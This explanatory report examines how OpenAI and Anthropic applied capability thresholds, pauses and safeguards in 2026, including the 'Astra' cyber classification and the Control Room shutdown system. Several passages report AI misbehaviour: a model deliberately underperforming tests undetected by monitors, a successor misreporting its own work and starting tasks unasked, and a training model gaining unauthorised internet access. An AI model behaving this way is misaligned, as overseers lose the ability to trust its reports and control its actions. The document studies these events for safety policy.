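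The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate exercise led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

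The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's announcement describes results on one browser and one operating system. Extrapolating from two systems to "many" takes some judgement, but these results are much closer to the actual harm than a score on a written test would be.

OpenAI had been applying the stricter rules to Astra since 7 August, so the finding led to few further changes. A reassuring result could have let OpenAI relax those rules, and the tests may have helped it design the safeguards. The main restriction announced with the designation was that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and defenders would get wider access later.

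OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in a special access programme got it first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The framework permits the release of a Critical model if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't measure how much of the expected loss remains, because a determined attacker can try many times and other layers of defence will stop some of the attempts.

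OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Someone using Astra in ChatGPT could review the flagged action and continue, but a program using it through OpenAI's servers would stop.

Tests of Astra also revealed a problem for future triggers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules without being told to. But if a model can hide an ability, any test for that ability will have a lower hit rate.

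### What the Astra trigger changed

The July incident and the Astra tests came only weeks apart, so it is hard to tell what each caused, but comparing OpenAI's rules for Astra with those for its other models helps. After the incident, OpenAI required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, and says it did so because of the finding about Astra.

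The two-week training pause probably had more to do with the incident than with Astra. OpenAI attributed the pause to both in its August announcement, but in September it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. Fortune (2026) also attributes the pause to the incident, and only the further security restrictions to Astra. OpenAI would therefore probably have paused even if its framework had contained no thresholds.

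It is less certain that OpenAI would also have locked down Astra without a framework. It had just suffered a serious security failure and might have restricted its best hacking model anyway. OpenAI never published an original release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. It released the model 27 days after the first announcement and would have spent some of that time on testing regardless.

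The High threshold did nothing to prevent the July incident. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have stopped it. But the High threshold mainly governs release, so these safeguards were applied at the wrong stage, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of its research systems. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, deals separately with research, internal use and public release.

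### Two results in September

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. At the end of September it cancelled the release because of its own test results. The new model was more likely than its predecessor to misreport what it had and hadn't done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It also sometimes started tasks without asking and tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't fully meet the company's standard.

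OpenAI made this decision because it was worried about how the model behaved. The framework's capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, so none of them required the cancellation. OpenAI's judgement added protection that the written triggers would not have provided. The company gave up less than it might seem, because it expects to reuse the model as the basis for others in the GPT-6 series.

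The decision would also have been hard to forecast. In early September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. Anyone extrapolating from that improvement would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to behave even better. The tests came just before the planned release, but that was early enough in this case because the protective action was to withhold the model, which takes no time to prepare.

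Anthropic's result that month, again a measurement, was partly reassuring. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Reaching the first threshold probably changed little, because Anthropic had been using filters against such weapons since 2025. Not reaching the next one mattered more, because it let Anthropic release the model without whatever further protection that threshold would have called for.

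So this kind of finding saves our developer money but also exposes it to its largest losses. How far to trust the finding depends on the hit rate of Anthropic's tests, which nobody can measure directly until some models are known to have crossed the higher threshold. If the finding was wrong, the error could go unnoticed for years.

### From triggers to standing rules

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), which summarises the company's November account. It was the second such pause in three months, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Both pauses followed accidents. No forecast or capability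 threshold triggered either one, although OpenAI's monitoring system detected the second accident.

OpenAI has since made some of this protection permanent. Its most advanced models now train without a live connection to the internet. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Before a model produces any output in a research task, the software running it must get permission from a central system called Control Room. Staff or the monitoring system can withdraw permission, and the output then stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This last rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

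For research, OpenAI has moved towards always protecting, a policy under which forecasts don't affect decisions. OpenAI accepts that safety cases will keep slowing its releases, but protection no longer depends on anyone noticing in time that a model has crossed a threshold.

The 35-second limit also makes late evidence more useful, just as a faster evacuation lets a city wait for a better storm forecast. The limit helps only with harms that staff or monitors can spot as they develop, and Control Room can't build a missing safeguard or recover stolen weights.

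On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. The delay did not follow a test result, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei said no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted it. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work, and the company has already fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

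This is the clearest case of a developer acting on an expectation, since the model didn't exist yet. But no published trigger required the delay and Anthropic gave no probability of a crossing, so the decision can't be checked against the cost-loss rule. The six-week delay gives up 12% to 23% of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so it now has shareholders who may object to delays.

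Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for the common standards described earlier. Some of what OpenAI lost was presumably business that went to rivals, so society lost less from the pause than OpenAI did.

### Advance warnings and late tests

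Four of these classifications can be compared by how long the developer had between its first public warning and its decision.

| Threshold | First public warning | Classification | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, High in biology | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | December 2025 | February 2026 | 2 months |
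| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

The first three warnings were forecasts about models that the company had not yet released or finished testing. In each case the company launched the model with its new safeguards already running. The fourth warning came from tests of Astra, and OpenAI had to stop work while it built the missing safeguards.

Forecasts may well have helped the first three cases go smoothly, since filters and security controls take time to build, but the cases don't prove it. Critical requires stronger safeguards than High, and requires them during development as well as at release, so Astra would have been harder to prepare for even with the same notice. OpenAI had also just raised its standards because of the July incident. And a company would have no reason to announce that it had delayed a launch by a month to finish its filters,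 so the first three cases may have gone less smoothly than they appear.

The warnings were too vague to score. Anthropic's "substantial probability" could mean 20% or 70%. OpenAI's statement that future models could reach High would have been true even if none of them did. A developer in the running example could still have acted on either warning, because both suggest a probability above 0.1.

In all four cases, the company also based its final classification on test results. It started preparing because of forecasts, then used the test results to decide which models got the safeguards. This is similar to the two-stage trigger for floods in Bangladesh, except that the flood agencies had written down both of their probabilities in advance.

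OpenAI's late discovery about Astra wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the running example, a developer that expects a perfect test before release can wait for the result and add safeguards only if the model has crossed the threshold, which happens one time in five. Protecting every model early costs 10, so waiting costs less on average as long as late safeguards cost less than 50. OpenAI's pauses were expensive, but preparing every earlier model for a Critical classification would have been expensive too.

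The calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong before the test. OpenAI didn't disclose in its announcements when during development Astra first became able to carry out such attacks, so outsiders can't tell how long the company worked with it under the weaker rules.

### The dispute over whether forecasting matters

None of OpenAI's announcements about Astra mentions a forecast from outside the company. In 2026, forecasters and their funders publicly debated whether such forecasts influence important decisions at all.

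The critics held that forecasters who say a forecast informed a policy or somebody's choice of career should also show what changed and whether the change was an improvement. They complained that people usually took the improvement for granted. They also thought that forecasting should have to meet a higher standard if it competes for money with other work on AI risk.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute agreed with much of this. He replied that the institute's work had informed decisions about AI companies' policies on when more capable models need more safeguards, and that the institute had also advised senior American national security officials. The institute could not publish most of the details because they were confidential, so it showed its case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the value of the work.

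He could describe one example openly. Forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament suggested that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, to offer grants for better benchmarks. That was a sensible decision, but it is only indirectly related to decisions about releasing a model.

The institute's claim may well be true. Companies keep such work private, and the institute produces the kind of forecast developers need, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce a risk. Its chief executive says decision-makers often find these conditional forecasts the most helpful. However, he disclosed an obvious interest in the claim, and the funders who see the private evidence have already chosen to pay for the work. He also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had been disappointing on AI capabilities,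 so a developer that relied on them might have made worse decisions.

Other people in the discussion worried that a company, on learning how dangerous its models are, might add just enough protection to keep going, or carry on regardless. One participant thought an early, limited disaster might have done more for safety by frightening governments into making laws. That is a gamble with other people's lives, and a disaster could as easily lead to bad laws or to none.

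The best public example on the other side is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which confirmed how good Claude Mythos was at hacking. From the outside, this result looked like an important reason for Anthropic's decision not to release the model to everyone. If it was, it fits the pattern of the Astra case, where the evidence that visibly changed a release came from measuring an existing model.

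A developer could provide better evidence about forecasts without publishing secrets. Before reading a commissioned forecast, its managers would write down what they intended to do, and afterwards record what they did. The company could then report that, say, three of its last 20 forecasts had changed a decision. It would take longer to establish whether those three changes were improvements, but critics would learn something new from the count alone.
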